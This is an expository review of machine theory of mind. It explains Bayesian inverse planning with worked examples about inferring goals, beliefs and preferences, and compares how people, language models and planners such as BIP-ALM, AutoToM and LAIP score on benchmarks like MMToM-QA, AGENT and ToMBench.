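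An observer who sees Nadia open the fridge can't tell her goal from that action alone. She may want milk or butter and think it is in there, or she may want a plate that she thinks her flatmate left in there under some cake. Or she may just be checking what to buy. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. The observer can only judge which combinations are more likely.

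### Inverse planning

Planning goes from a belief and a goal to an action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand actions by running this process in reverse: they ask which mental states would have made the observed action a sensible plan. For a belief $b$, a goal $g$ and actions $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(b, g \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would act this way. The second is how likely that combination was before she acted. BigToM's backward questions are a special case in which the story states the desire and the model has to infer only the belief.

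Suppose that Nadia wants either milk or a plate, and that each is equally likely. She opens the fridge with probability 0.8 if she wants milk and 0.1 if she wants a plate. After she opens it, the probability that she wants milk is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

This assumes that Nadia thinks the milk is in the fridge. But she may think it is still in a shopping bag by the door. In that case, even if she wants milk, she has little reason to open the fridge, so the probability that she opens it is low, say 0.1, the same as if she wanted a plate. The answer then depends on how likely the observer thought each belief was beforehand.

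| Prior probability that she thinks the milk is in the fridge | She wants milk | She wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the observer is sure Nadia thinks the milk is in the bag, and he learns nothing about whether she wants milk or a plate from seeing her open the fridge. In the row above, three explanations remain about equally likely: she wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge (0.30), she wants milk and thinks it is in the bag (0.33), or she wants a plate (0.37). So an observer who ignores what Nadia might believe will be far too confident about what she wants.

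Later actions can overturn the first guess. In the simple case, the probability that Nadia wants milk is 0.89. Suppose she then looks in the fridge, where milk is in plain view, and closes the door without taking anything. If someone who wants milk would do that one time in twenty, and someone who wants a plate nineteen times in twenty, the probability that she wants milk falls to about 0.30.

For a longer sequence, an inverse planner multiplies these factors together and also tracks how the person's belief changes. In the version that Jin and colleagues use for MMToM-QA, the calculation amounts to

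$$P(g, b^{0:t} \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b^0) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(b^\tau \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^\tau)\; \pi(a^\tau \mid g, b^\tau)$$

where $s^\tau$ is the state of the world at step $\tau$ and $\pi$ is the probability that a person with this goal and belief takes this action. To get $\pi$, they treat the person as a planner with a limited view. She updates her beliefs from what she can see and picks the actions that best serve her goal, although a realistic model also has to allow for some poor choices.

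### Seven kinds of question about a search

MMToM-QA has seven types of questions about people searching a flat, three about beliefs (100 questions each) and four about goals (75 each). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with both video and text, where guessing would score 50.

| What the person does | Right answer | People | GPT-4V | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about to open a container that holds the object she is said to want | She thinks it is inside | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
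| Is about to open a container that does not hold it | She thinks it is inside | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Passed a container earlier, is still searching and has not gone back | She thinks it is not inside | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| Ignored one object and walks towards a container that holds another, unseen one | She wants the unseen object | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Walks towards a container, and the question says she doesn't think a certain object is in it | She wants something else | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
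| Opens a container and closes it without taking anything | She wants something that wasn't inside | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Walks towards one container on a route that leads on to another | She wants the object further along | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| All questions | | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |

The human scores come from 180 people who answered a random sample of 120 questions. On each of these questions, most respondents chose the answer the benchmark counts as correct.

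GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did about as well as humans when the object was where the person thought it was. When the object was somewhere else, the model was right only 13 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that it mistook the true state of the world for what the person believed. Three-year-olds make the same error about Sally's marble, although here the model had to infer the belief from the person's search.

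GPT-4V did worst on questions where someone opened a container and closed it again, getting only 4 per cent right. In one example, Mary opens a cabinet containing a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle. The answer should be the bottle, because she left the chips, just as Nadia probably doesn't want milk if she sees some and leaves it. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V assumed the goal had to be something in the container.

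The other test conditions support this explanation. With the video alone, GPT-4V got 48 per cent of the same questions right, close to guessing. Adding the text, which lists what is in each container, lowered its accuracy to 4 per cent, and GPT-4 with the text alone got 2.7 per cent. So the model seems to have misused the text by matching the container the person opened to an object listed as being inside it.

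People also did worse with less information, scoring 93 per cent with both the video and the text, 82.5 with the text alone and 68.9 with the video alone. On the goal questions, they scored 88.5 per cent with both and 74.0 with the text alone. That text-only score is the fairer comparison for a text-only model, and GPT-4 scored 34.0. Because people did better with both, the video and text in MMToM-QA are not fully redundant. This partly answers *MuMA-ToM* (2024), which argues that each covers all aspects of the scene, making it hard to tell what either contributes.

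### A language model inside a planner

The last column of the table shows Jin and colleagues' own method, BIP-ALM, which stands for Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models. It works in four steps:

1. One program turns the video into a list of objects and where they are, and GPT-4 does the same for the text, in statements such as In(apple, fridge).
2. The method merges the two lists and keeps track of what the person could have seen at each step, and so of what she should believe.
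3. It turns the two answer options into two hypotheses about her goal and belief.
4. A small language model estimates how likely each of her actions would be under each hypothesis, and the method picks the hypothesis that explains them better.

The language model therefore only has to predict actions, which is a more familiar task than answering the question itself. The best version of BIP-ALM used LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and reached 76.7 per cent with both video and text. The same LLaMA 2 model alone scored 50.3 per cent on the text questions.

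The comparison with GPT-4V isn't quite even, because Jin and colleagues trained the small model on 1,000 videos of simulated people in similar households. But Video-LLaMA 2, a video model, did no better than chance overall after training on the same videos. Jin and colleagues also had three people steer the simulated character through two new apartments, and the method worked on these real human choices too. The method had trouble when the answer depended on a person's exact path through the room, and it could not fill in what the video didn't show.

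BIP-ALM needs a hand-built description of the household and the mental states. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having a language model build the description for each question. AutoToM starts with the fewest mental states that might answer the question and only the latest step of the story. The language model suggests possible values for each state and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and ordinary arithmetic combines the probabilities into an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier step and tries again.

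It decides when to stop by weighing its uncertainty against the complexity of its model $M$:

$$U = -H - 0.02\,|M|$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0.693 when two options are equally likely, and $|M|$ is the number of hidden mental variables. AutoToM stops once $U$ reaches −0.693. In one BigToM story, a monkey nibbles the roses in Kavya's shop without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first model has two hidden variables, what she saw and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, so $U$ is −0.733. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action to the model. Someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises.

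With two hidden variables and two options, AutoToM accepts an answer once its probability reaches about 64 per cent, which is quite a low threshold. But considering earlier steps in a story doesn't necessarily improve its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made it consider every step in the MMToM-QA stories, its accuracy fell from 83 to 76 per cent, and it used more than five times as much text per question.

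### Reasoning helped with beliefs more than goals

Zhang and colleagues also ran MMToM-QA on newer language models, including three reasoning models. They gave every system the same written description, which combined the information from the video and the text.

| System | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 57.0 | 44.7 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 63.0 | 36.3 | 49.7 |
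| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 73.3 | 34.7 | 54.0 |
| o3-mini-high (reasoning) | 88.7 | 40.7 | 64.7 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-4o | 64.3 | 48.0 | 56.2 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 |

The best reasoning model, o3-mini-high, scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o on beliefs but only 8 points higher on goals. All five language models scored below chance on goals, which is around 50 per cent, so they must have favoured the wrong option rather than guessed. Always choosing the option that GPT-4o rejected would give a score of about 68 per cent on goals, nearly as high as AutoToM's. One wrong assumption, such as that people open cabinets to get what is in them, could produce scores like these. A longer chain of reasoning won't help much if it starts from that assumption.

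AutoToM used GPT-4o for all its individual judgements, and still scored 39 points higher than GPT-4o did by itself. GPT-4o could evidently judge fairly well whether an action would make sense for someone with a given belief and goal, but it was bad at comparing the possible explanations. GPT-4 had a similar problem with BigToM, where it reasoned much better from beliefs to actions than from actions to beliefs. But we shouldn't credit GPT-4o with AutoToM's score, because the researchers supplied the rule that beliefs and goals jointly cause actions, which is arguably the most important part of a theory of mind.

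BIP-ALM scored 20 points lower in Zhang and colleagues' test than in its original one. They ran it with GPT-4o instead of the small model that Jin and colleagues had trained on household activity, which probably explains much of the drop. Even AutoToM scored noticeably lower on the goal questions than people, who scored 88.5 per cent.

Scoring only whether a model chooses the right option is also rather crude, because a good observer should be unsure when the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' confidence with people's judgements from two earlier studies, in which participants watched a figure move around a grid. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 study, the figure could see everything, and participants judged which object it was heading for. In a 2017 study by Baker and others, the figure was looking for a food truck and could see only part of the area,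 so participants judged both what it wanted and which truck it thought was round the corner. The table shows the correlation between each model's confidence and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Judgement | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, full view | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desire, partial view | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
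| Belief, partial view | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

With a full view, o3-mini-high matched people's judgements slightly better than AutoToM did. With a partial view, it matched their judgements of desire much less closely, and its judgements of belief were unrelated to theirs. So language models could infer a goal from movement when the figure's beliefs didn't matter, but they struggled to infer a desire and a belief together, as in the example of the milk and the shopping bag.

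In another experiment, a helper in a simulated household guessed what another character was trying to do and tried to help. Tasks finished 27.7 per cent faster when the helper used AutoToM's guesses, 6.8 per cent faster with GPT-4o's, and 6.3 per cent faster with randomly chosen goals. GPT-4o's guesses were therefore hardly more useful than random ones, though their results varied less.

The reasoning models in these comparisons date from around the start of 2025. Later studies differ on how much reasoning helps with theory of mind in general. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that reasoning models handle changed stories better, and attributes this to finding the right solution more reliably rather than to a new kind of social reasoning. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three benchmarks and found that reasoning models did not consistently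 beat the others and sometimes did worse. Accuracy fell as responses got longer.

### Who is Bob following?

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program, StorySim, that generates new stories. A researcher specifies the characters, a map of locations, the number of events and a few events that must happen at set times. The program fills in the rest at random while keeping the story consistent. Most of the stories are lists of movements, such as "Bob enters room_2", and the belief stories run to 100 events. The stories are very unlikely to be in a model's training data. Twelve students answered 96 per cent of a sample of the belief questions correctly.

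One of the tasks concerns goals. In an example story, these moves by two of the characters are scattered among those of five others:

1. Frank enters room 2.
2. Bob enters room 2.
3. Frank enters the hallway.
4. Bob enters the hallway.
5. Frank enters room 4.
6. Bob enters room 4.

The question is who Bob is clearly trying to follow, and the answer is Frank. Inverse planning gives this answer because Bob would match Frank's three moves nearly every time if he were following him, but only about once in 216 tries if he were choosing at random among six locations.

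Every model that Getachew and Saparov tested did worst on the goal task, scoring higher on preferences and on first- and second-order beliefs. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the runs used model versions from October 2026. o3-mini scored highest on goals despite being much older than GPT-5.4, so newer models are not always better at this task.

This fits with the low goal scores on MMToM-QA, but the two tasks are hard in different ways. In MMToM-QA, someone who wants a condiment bottle may open several cabinets that don't contain one, so the observer has to consider her beliefs. Bob's beliefs hardly matter, because he can see where Frank goes. The difficulty is probably in comparing Bob's path with everyone else's, and a model could fail at that even if it has the concept of following someone.

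Getachew and Saparov designed control questions to separate these two kinds of failure, but only for the stories about belief. Suppose Bob sees Alice leave for another room, and she later moves again without his knowledge. The theory-of-mind question asks where Bob thinks Alice is. The control, which they call a world-modelling question, asks where Alice went when she and Bob were in the same room. Both questions have the same answer and require tracking the same events, but the control doesn't mention anyone's thoughts. In a second control, an unnamed person moves objects instead of the characters moving themselves.

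They used second-order versions of these questions to compare GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models. All of them did far better on the controls than on the questions about minds, where GPT-5.4 was only 9 points ahead of GPT-4. The models could often find the relevant event when the question described it, but failed when they had to work out which event mattered. Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning about minds, though, because the controls also specify which moment to look for.

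A similar control for the goal task would be to ask models whose path Bob's path repeats. If they failed that as well, their low scores would be weak evidence about their ability to infer goals. The evidence for a real weakness in inferring goals would be much stronger if they passed the control but still couldn't tell who Bob was following.

On the belief stories, DeepSeek-R1 most often failed because it ran out of space before reaching an answer. In one case it kept listing the characters' movements, incorrectly identified errors in the story, and started again. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as responses get longer.

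### Finished tasks and unfinished journeys

A goal is also easier to infer when the observer has seen more of the task. In SoMi-ToM, the benchmark set in Minecraft, three characters work to make an object such as a boat, a chest or a door. All three objects require planks and a crafting table, so the early steps are the same for each. The steps differ only later, when a boat uses five planks, a batch of doors six and a chest eight.

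In SoMi-ToM, Fan and colleagues show models videos of the whole task, with subtitles of what the characters say. The models were better at naming the goal than at saying what a particular character had done, though they averaged 26.4 points below people across both kinds of question. The better result on goals doesn't contradict MMToM-QA, because clips in MMToM-QA stop while the person is still searching, whereas by the end of a SoMi-ToM video the characters have usually talked about the object and made it. Some models still mistook an intermediate step for the final goal, or relied on what a character first intended rather than what it did.

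Doering and colleagues' test uses unfinished journeys by simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations of six kinds. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences among the destinations and a belief about which ones are open. On each trip, the simulator picks a kind of destination according to those preferences, then a specific one that the pedestrian believes is open, and the pedestrian walks there by a nearly direct route. This keeps the preference, belief, goal and action separate, and the researchers know the true value of each. They used a simulation because records of real people's movements aren't labeled with what the people believed or wanted.

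The tested system is a neural network trained for this task, not a language model. Its input is ten of a pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. From the earlier and recent trips, it estimates what he likes and which places he thinks are closed. For example, if he used to visit a café often but has lately stopped, he may think it has closed. The network then combines these estimates with his current path to predict where he is going.

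Inverse planning serves here as an approximate upper limit on performance. Doering and colleagues' version starts with odds based on how often the pedestrian has visited each place and updates them as he walks. Because the simulated pedestrians take nearly direct routes, as the method assumes, it comes close to the best possible prediction. Such a limit is useful because the first few steps of a walk may fit several destinations, in which case no observer could be sure of the right one.

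The network predicted destinations better than networks that were given only the current path or were not trained on beliefs and preferences. The researchers also changed its estimates of a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs to see how its predictions changed. When they changed the estimated preference to another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted towards places that offered it. The network also became less likely to predict that the pedestrian was going to a place if they changed the estimate so that he believed it was closed, though this effect was less straightforward.

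## Preferences and constraints: what a choice reveals

Doering and colleagues wrote down in advance what the simulated pedestrians in their town prefer. No such list exists for real people, so an observer has to infer their preferences from their choices, which also depend on the options available to them.

Suppose Tom takes the bus to work. He may like buses, which is a preference, or he may not have a car, which is a constraint. A constraint can also discourage an option without ruling it out. For example, Tom may own a car but leave it at home because parking near the office is expensive.

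Suppose that half of Tom's colleagues own a car, that half would rather take the bus than drive, and that the two facts are unrelated. If people take the bus unless they own a car and prefer driving, three quarters of them will come by bus, and two thirds of those will prefer it. So seeing Tom on the bus raises both the probability that he prefers it and the probability that he has no car from 0.50 to 0.67.

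| What the observer knows about cars | Probability that Tom prefers the bus, once she has seen him take it |
|---|---|
| Tom owns one | 1.00 |
| 90 per cent of his colleagues own one | 0.91 |
| Half of them own one | 0.67 |
| 10 per cent of them own one | 0.53 |
| Tom doesn't own one | 0.50 |

Evidence for one explanation weakens the case for the other. If the observer learns that Tom has no car, the bus ride stops being evidence about his tastes, and the probability falls back to 0.50. If she learns instead that he hates buses, she can conclude that he has no car. An observer who assumes one of the two will often be wrong about the other, so she has to infer them together. Seeing Tom choose in different circumstances also helps. She would learn more about his tastes from one bus ride on a day when a friend had offered him a lift than from a year of ordinary commuting.

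Like all inverse planning, this takes for granted that Tom's choices make sense.

### Four scenarios from research on infants

AGENT (Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint, uTility), a benchmark of 3D animations by Shu and colleagues, tests this kind of reasoning in a very simple world. The agents are spheres, cones and cubes that cross walls, ramps, platforms and gaps to reach coloured objects. A model watches an agent in the familiarisation phase, then rates how surprising the test video is. Each of the four scenarios follows an experiment on infants, and Shu and colleagues added variants to each so that a model couldn't succeed with a simple rule.

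The goal preferences scenario follows a 1998 experiment by Woodward, in which infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place, which now held the other toy. In AGENT, the agent is expected to go to the object it chose before. The two objects swap sides in only half of the test videos, so a model can't rely on the agent always going to the same side or changing sides. The four variants also differ in how hard the objects are to reach in the test video. In two, both objects are equally hard to reach, and in the other two, the less preferred object is harder to reach.

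AGENT's action efficiency scenario follows a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues. One-year-olds saw a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle, and they looked longer if it still jumped once the barrier was gone. The simplest variant has the same design, so a model could pass it with the rule "jump if there is an obstacle in the scene". In three other variants, an obstacle is still there but the old detour no longer makes sense, because the obstacle is out of the way, is smaller, or has a door or bridge in it. A model might then learn to expect whatever path is closest to a straight line. That rule fails in the fifth variant, where the surprising agent goes straight through a solid wall.

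Infants can also reason in the other direction, from an action to a hidden constraint. Csibra and colleagues showed in 2003 that one-year-olds who see an agent jump and land behind a screen expect there to be an obstacle behind it. This is the unobserved constraints scenario, and it uses the same logic as concluding that a man who hates buses but takes one has no car. In the AGENT version, the agent takes a curved path to an object, and a screen hides the middle of the path. When the screen falls, the expected video shows an obstacle that justifies the detour, while the surprising video in the first variant shows an empty space. A model could pass that variant by treating any empty space as surprising, so the surprising video in the second variant shows an obstacle that doesn't justify the detour, such as a low wall or a wall with a doorway.

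The cost–reward trade-offs scenario follows a 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who found that infants infer which of two objects an agent prefers from how hard it is willing to work for each. The scenario has four familiarisation videos and shows the two objects together only in the test.

### What climbing a wall reveals

Give the obstacles in the trade-offs scenario some invented costs. The four familiarisation videos are then as follows:

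1. The agent climbs a wall of cost 4 to reach object A.
2. It gives up on A when the wall costs 6.
3. It climbs a wall of cost 1 to reach object B.
4. It gives up on B when the wall costs 4.

If the agent weighs the reward $R$ of an object against the cost $C$ of getting there, the value of going is

$$U = R - C$$

and the agent should go only if this is above zero, taking staying put to be worth nothing. The first two videos therefore put the value of A between 4 and 6, and the last two put the value of B between 1 and 4. When both objects are equally easy to reach, the agent should choose A. If each is behind a wall of cost 1, for example, A is worth between 3 and 5 after the climb, and B between 0 and 3.

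The observer can draw this conclusion without seeing the agent choose between A and B, because the walls provide a common scale for measuring both.

The second video has the same ambiguity as Tom and the bus. The agent may have given up on A because A wasn't worth a climb of 6, or because it couldn't climb a wall that high, in which case A might be worth 10 or 100. Inability can't explain why the agent refused to climb for B in the fourth video, since it had already made a climb of 4 to reach A. So only the upper limit on A is doubtful. A still ranks above B under either explanation, because the ranking only requires that A be worth more than 4 and B less.

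In one variant of the test, the two objects have equal obstacles or none, and in the other, the less preferred object, B, has the harder obstacle. The agent should pick A in both, so a model that has worked out the ranking can ignore the obstacles. A stricter test, which AGENT does not include, would put the wall with a penalty of 4 in front of A and leave B in the open. Going for A would be worth between 0 and 2, and going for B between 1 and 4. If every value within those ranges is equally likely, the agent should choose B about eleven times in twelve, even though it prefers A.

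### A planner and a neural network

Shu and colleagues asked 300 people to rate a quarter of the test trials on a scale from "not at all surprising" to "extremely surprising". Nobody saw both versions of a scene, and the average rating was always higher for the surprising version. A single person's ratings put the two versions in the right order 91 per cent of the time.

They also built two models. BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) is an inverse planner with a physics simulator inside it. It works in five steps:

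1. It rebuilds the scene roughly in the simulator, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for the agent and the objects.
2. It proposes what each object might be worth to the agent and how much effort might cost it.
3. For each proposal, a planner finds the path that maximises reward minus cost.
4. It gives more weight to proposals whose paths lie close to what the agent did in the familiarisation videos.
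5. It predicts the agent's path in the test video and compares it with the real one to rate the surprise.

The other model, ToMnet-G, is a neural network with no built-in planner or physics. It condenses the familiarisation videos into a short numerical description of the agent, predicts the agent's path from it, and measures surprise in a similar way. It extends ToMnet, a 2018 network that learned to predict the behaviour of simulated agents on a grid.

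The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random ratings would score 50. For the last two columns, the models were trained only on the other three scenarios.

| Scenario | People | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK, new scenario | ToMnet-G, new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 71 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 97 | 98 | 95 | 65 |
| Unobserved constraints | 92 | 90 | 89 | 87 | 73 |
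| Cost–reward trade-offs | 87 | 95 | 89 | 92 | 75 |
| All | 91 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 71 |

After training on all the training data, the network nearly matched people overall. It averaged 84 per cent on goal preferences. It got every trial right in the two variants where the less preferred object was harder to reach, but scored 57 and 67 per cent where both objects were equally hard to reach. According to Shu and colleagues, the network relied on the agent always moving away from the object behind the harder obstacle, instead of inferring which object the agent preferred.

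The cue also explains much of what looks like generalisation. On the trade-offs scenario, a network not trained on it scored 95 per cent when the less preferred object was behind a harder obstacle and 55 per cent when the obstacles were equal. Only the second score depends on knowing which object the agent prefers, and it is close to chance. BIPaCK scored 83 per cent on the same trials, about the same as people.

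Holding out a single variant could hurt performance more than holding out a whole scenario. When the network trained on every action efficiency variant except the one where the agent goes through a wall, it scored 5 per cent on the held-out variant. In nearly every trial, it rated walking through a solid wall as less surprising than going around. It had probably learned to expect the straighter path, which was the expected one in all its training examples.

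BIPaCK lost hardly any accuracy on new scenarios, but it had less to learn because Shu and colleagues gave it the planner, the physics and the idea that agents pursue objects. Both models also received the true positions of everything in the scene, information that Shu and colleagues acknowledge isn't given in real scenes. Still, BIPaCK wasn't just running the program that made the videos, since it used a different physics engine and the agents in the videos followed hand-written movement rules.

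The scores on unobserved constraints also need careful interpretation. Before the models processed the data, Shu and colleagues removed the screen and filled in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve. The two models therefore only had to judge whether the agent's path made sense once the obstacle, or the lack of one, was in view, without having to guess in advance what was behind the screen.

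Learning all this from examples alone is possible in principle but very inefficient. The original ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that an infant learning the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

### Language models and the cost of a path

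AGENT dates from 2021, before today's language models, and was built for models that process video. No one appears to have published results on it for a language model or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The Baby Intuitions Benchmark also tests preferences, but it leaves out hidden obstacles and trade-offs. Researchers still use surprise ratings to test video models on physics. For example, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) computes surprise scores for the videos in the IntPhys2 benchmark.

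Of the tests given to vision-language models, the closest to the trade-offs scenario uses 47 pictures of an astronaut from an earlier study of people by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues. Each picture shows the astronaut's path across different kinds of ground and which care packages it collected. An astronaut who takes a long way round a patch of ground probably finds it hard to cross, and one who crosses hard ground for a package probably values it. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) asked five models to rate how hard the ground was for the astronaut to cross and how much it valued the packages, then compared the answers with the average ratings of 90 people.

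The models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's. The coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for rewards, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in step. Claude 3 Opus had the highest coefficient, 0.39. Two of the smaller models gave every picture the same rating on one of the two kinds of question.

This result is weak evidence about reasoning. Most of the models also had trouble counting the packages in the picture, and a model that can't do that can't infer much from the one the astronaut picked. GPT-4V could count them fairly well and still didn't match people's ratings closely, which is slightly better evidence. Small changes to the wording of the prompt also affected the answers. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and vision-language models have improved greatly since then.

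### The closed restaurant

Describing a scene in text removes the problem of perception. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) described a building with three restaurants to GPT-4o and had it follow someone looking for lunch. The prompt listed the rooms, the paths between them and what is visible from where. It also said that restaurants are almost always open but sometimes closed.

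The person starts in a room where she can see only the Chinese restaurant. She walks through a second room to a third, where she can see whether the Japanese restaurant is open. Then she turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The Mexican restaurant is open throughout.

If the Japanese restaurant was closed, her route fits someone who likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. She passed up the Chinese restaurant at first and settled for it when she found her favourite closed. If the Japanese restaurant was open, the same route doesn't fit any strong ranking, and she may have been choosing at random or have no firm preference. What we can infer about her preferences from the same route therefore depends on whether the Japanese restaurant was open.

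GPT-4o started with twenty hypotheses about her tastes, each with a probability of 5 per cent. The table shows the final probability it assigned to the ranking "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican".

| Method | Japanese restaurant closed | Japanese restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Inverse planning with GPT-4o | 48.4 | 0.3 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o gave the right answer a lower probability after she moved than before. It also gave that answer a slightly higher probability in the case where it was wrong than in the case where it was right. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the figure for the closed restaurant to 11.9 per cent. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, led GPT-4o to give a higher probability to her preferring Chinese food, which is simply what she ended up eating.

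Like AutoToM, Gelpí and colleagues' LAIP method (second row) uses the language model to make the individual judgements and ordinary arithmetic to combine them. They repeated the test with ten routes and seven language models. With LAIP, all seven models' answers correlated with those of an ideal reasoner, and GPT-4o's correlation was 0.94. None of the plain prompts produced a significant correlation. When the language models had to do the final arithmetic themselves, only three of the seven still produced a significant correlation, so some of the difficulty lay in combining the probabilities rather than in reasoning about minds.

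LAIP also helped with questions about what people choose not to do. On the MMToM-QA questions about someone who opens a container and takes nothing, it raised GPT-4's text-only score from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent. People given only the text scored 65.0 per cent.

Gelpí and colleagues then tried a less tidy story. Carol is planning a surprise birthday party for a colleague, Alice, and has to book a restaurant without asking Alice what she likes. Carol sees Alice choose food on four occasions. On three of them, Alice eats something she wouldn't normally pick because of what is available, where they are or an illness. On the fourth, she chooses Thai food.

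As Gelpí and colleagues point out, someone who eats at the only restaurant in a small town hasn't shown that she likes the food there. Illness is also a constraint, because it changes what Alice can comfortably eat without changing what she likes. Her real favourites include Thai and Indian food. With the plain prompt, the model gave those two hypotheses a combined probability of 0.047 and gave 0.622 to the hypothesis that she likes plain or comfort food, because it treated her forced choices as signs of her taste. With LAIP, it gave her real favourites 0.371.

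This last test uses a single story, in which another language model, Gemma 2, played Alice. The restaurant results are better supported but have no human scores for comparison. All the language models in the study came out in 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Reasoning models made uneven gains on MMToM-QA, so it is hard to guess how they would do here.

### Wants and tastes in the large text benchmarks

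The big text benchmarks include questions about desires, but few require the model to infer a preference. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 882 questions about beliefs and 180 about desires. The desire questions are of four kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Chinese version, the one that twenty graduate students also took.

| What the question is about | Questions | People | GPT-4 (November 2023) |
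|---|---|---|---|
| One person with several desires | 20 | 100 | 95.0 |
| How desires affect actions and emotions | 100 | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| Someone who acts or speaks against a desire | 40 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| People who want different things | 20 | 70.0 | 50.0 |

More than half of the questions are therefore of the second kind, and those come from a test of persuasion. In one story, six-year-old Xiao Hong really wants to go to the amusement park, but her father objects that it is noisy. The model has to say how she persuades him. The story states what both of them want, so the model has to judge which argument would work on the father. People agreed with the answer key only about 72 per cent of the time.

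The questions about different wants come closest to testing tastes, but there are only 20, so GPT-4's shortfall is four questions. An earlier GPT-4 version, from June 2023, scored the same as people. In one example, Li Hua loves outdoor adventures and Wang Fang prefers a quiet library, and the question is where Li Hua plans to take Wang Fang for the weekend. Again, the story states both preferences outright.

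One of the stories about acting against a desire does contain a constraint. Xiao Ming wants to play games at a friend's house at the weekend, but he has a lot of homework left. When his father asks whether he would like to go out and play, he says no. The model has to say whether his answer is true and why he gave it. A reader who took the answer literally would conclude that he doesn't want to play, the same mistake as concluding that Tom must like buses. GPT-4 did about as well as people on questions of this kind, but the set also includes other kinds of contradiction, such as a girl pretending to be a superhero.

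*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a larger set of questions on tastes. It adapts 46 kinds of psychological task and tests 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. One of the tasks is the yummy-yucky task, which goes back to a 1997 study by Repacholi and Gopnik. In that study, an adult acted as if she loved raw broccoli and found crackers disgusting, then held out her hand for more. The 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, while the 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they liked themselves.

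The models averaged about 95 per cent on questions about one person with several desires and about 60 per cent on the yummy-yucky task. Llama 2 7B scored below 20 per cent, worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it must have favoured a wrong answer. It may have relied on what most people like, much as the younger toddlers relied on their own taste.

Across all 46 tasks, however, the Llama 2 models scored around 50 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80. The best current models may therefore score far above the 60 per cent average on differing tastes. Tong and colleagues required models to answer immediately, without written reasoning, which probably lowered some models' scores.

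Current models can still make mistakes when a question combines a desire with someone else's belief about it. In the *CoMMET* story about a boy who stops wanting a race car, most errors came at the end, when the model had to explain why a character was surprised or confused. The usual wrong answer, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave, was that the boy believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. This is an error about a second-order belief, what the boy thought his mother knew, and doesn't show that the models misunderstood what he wanted.

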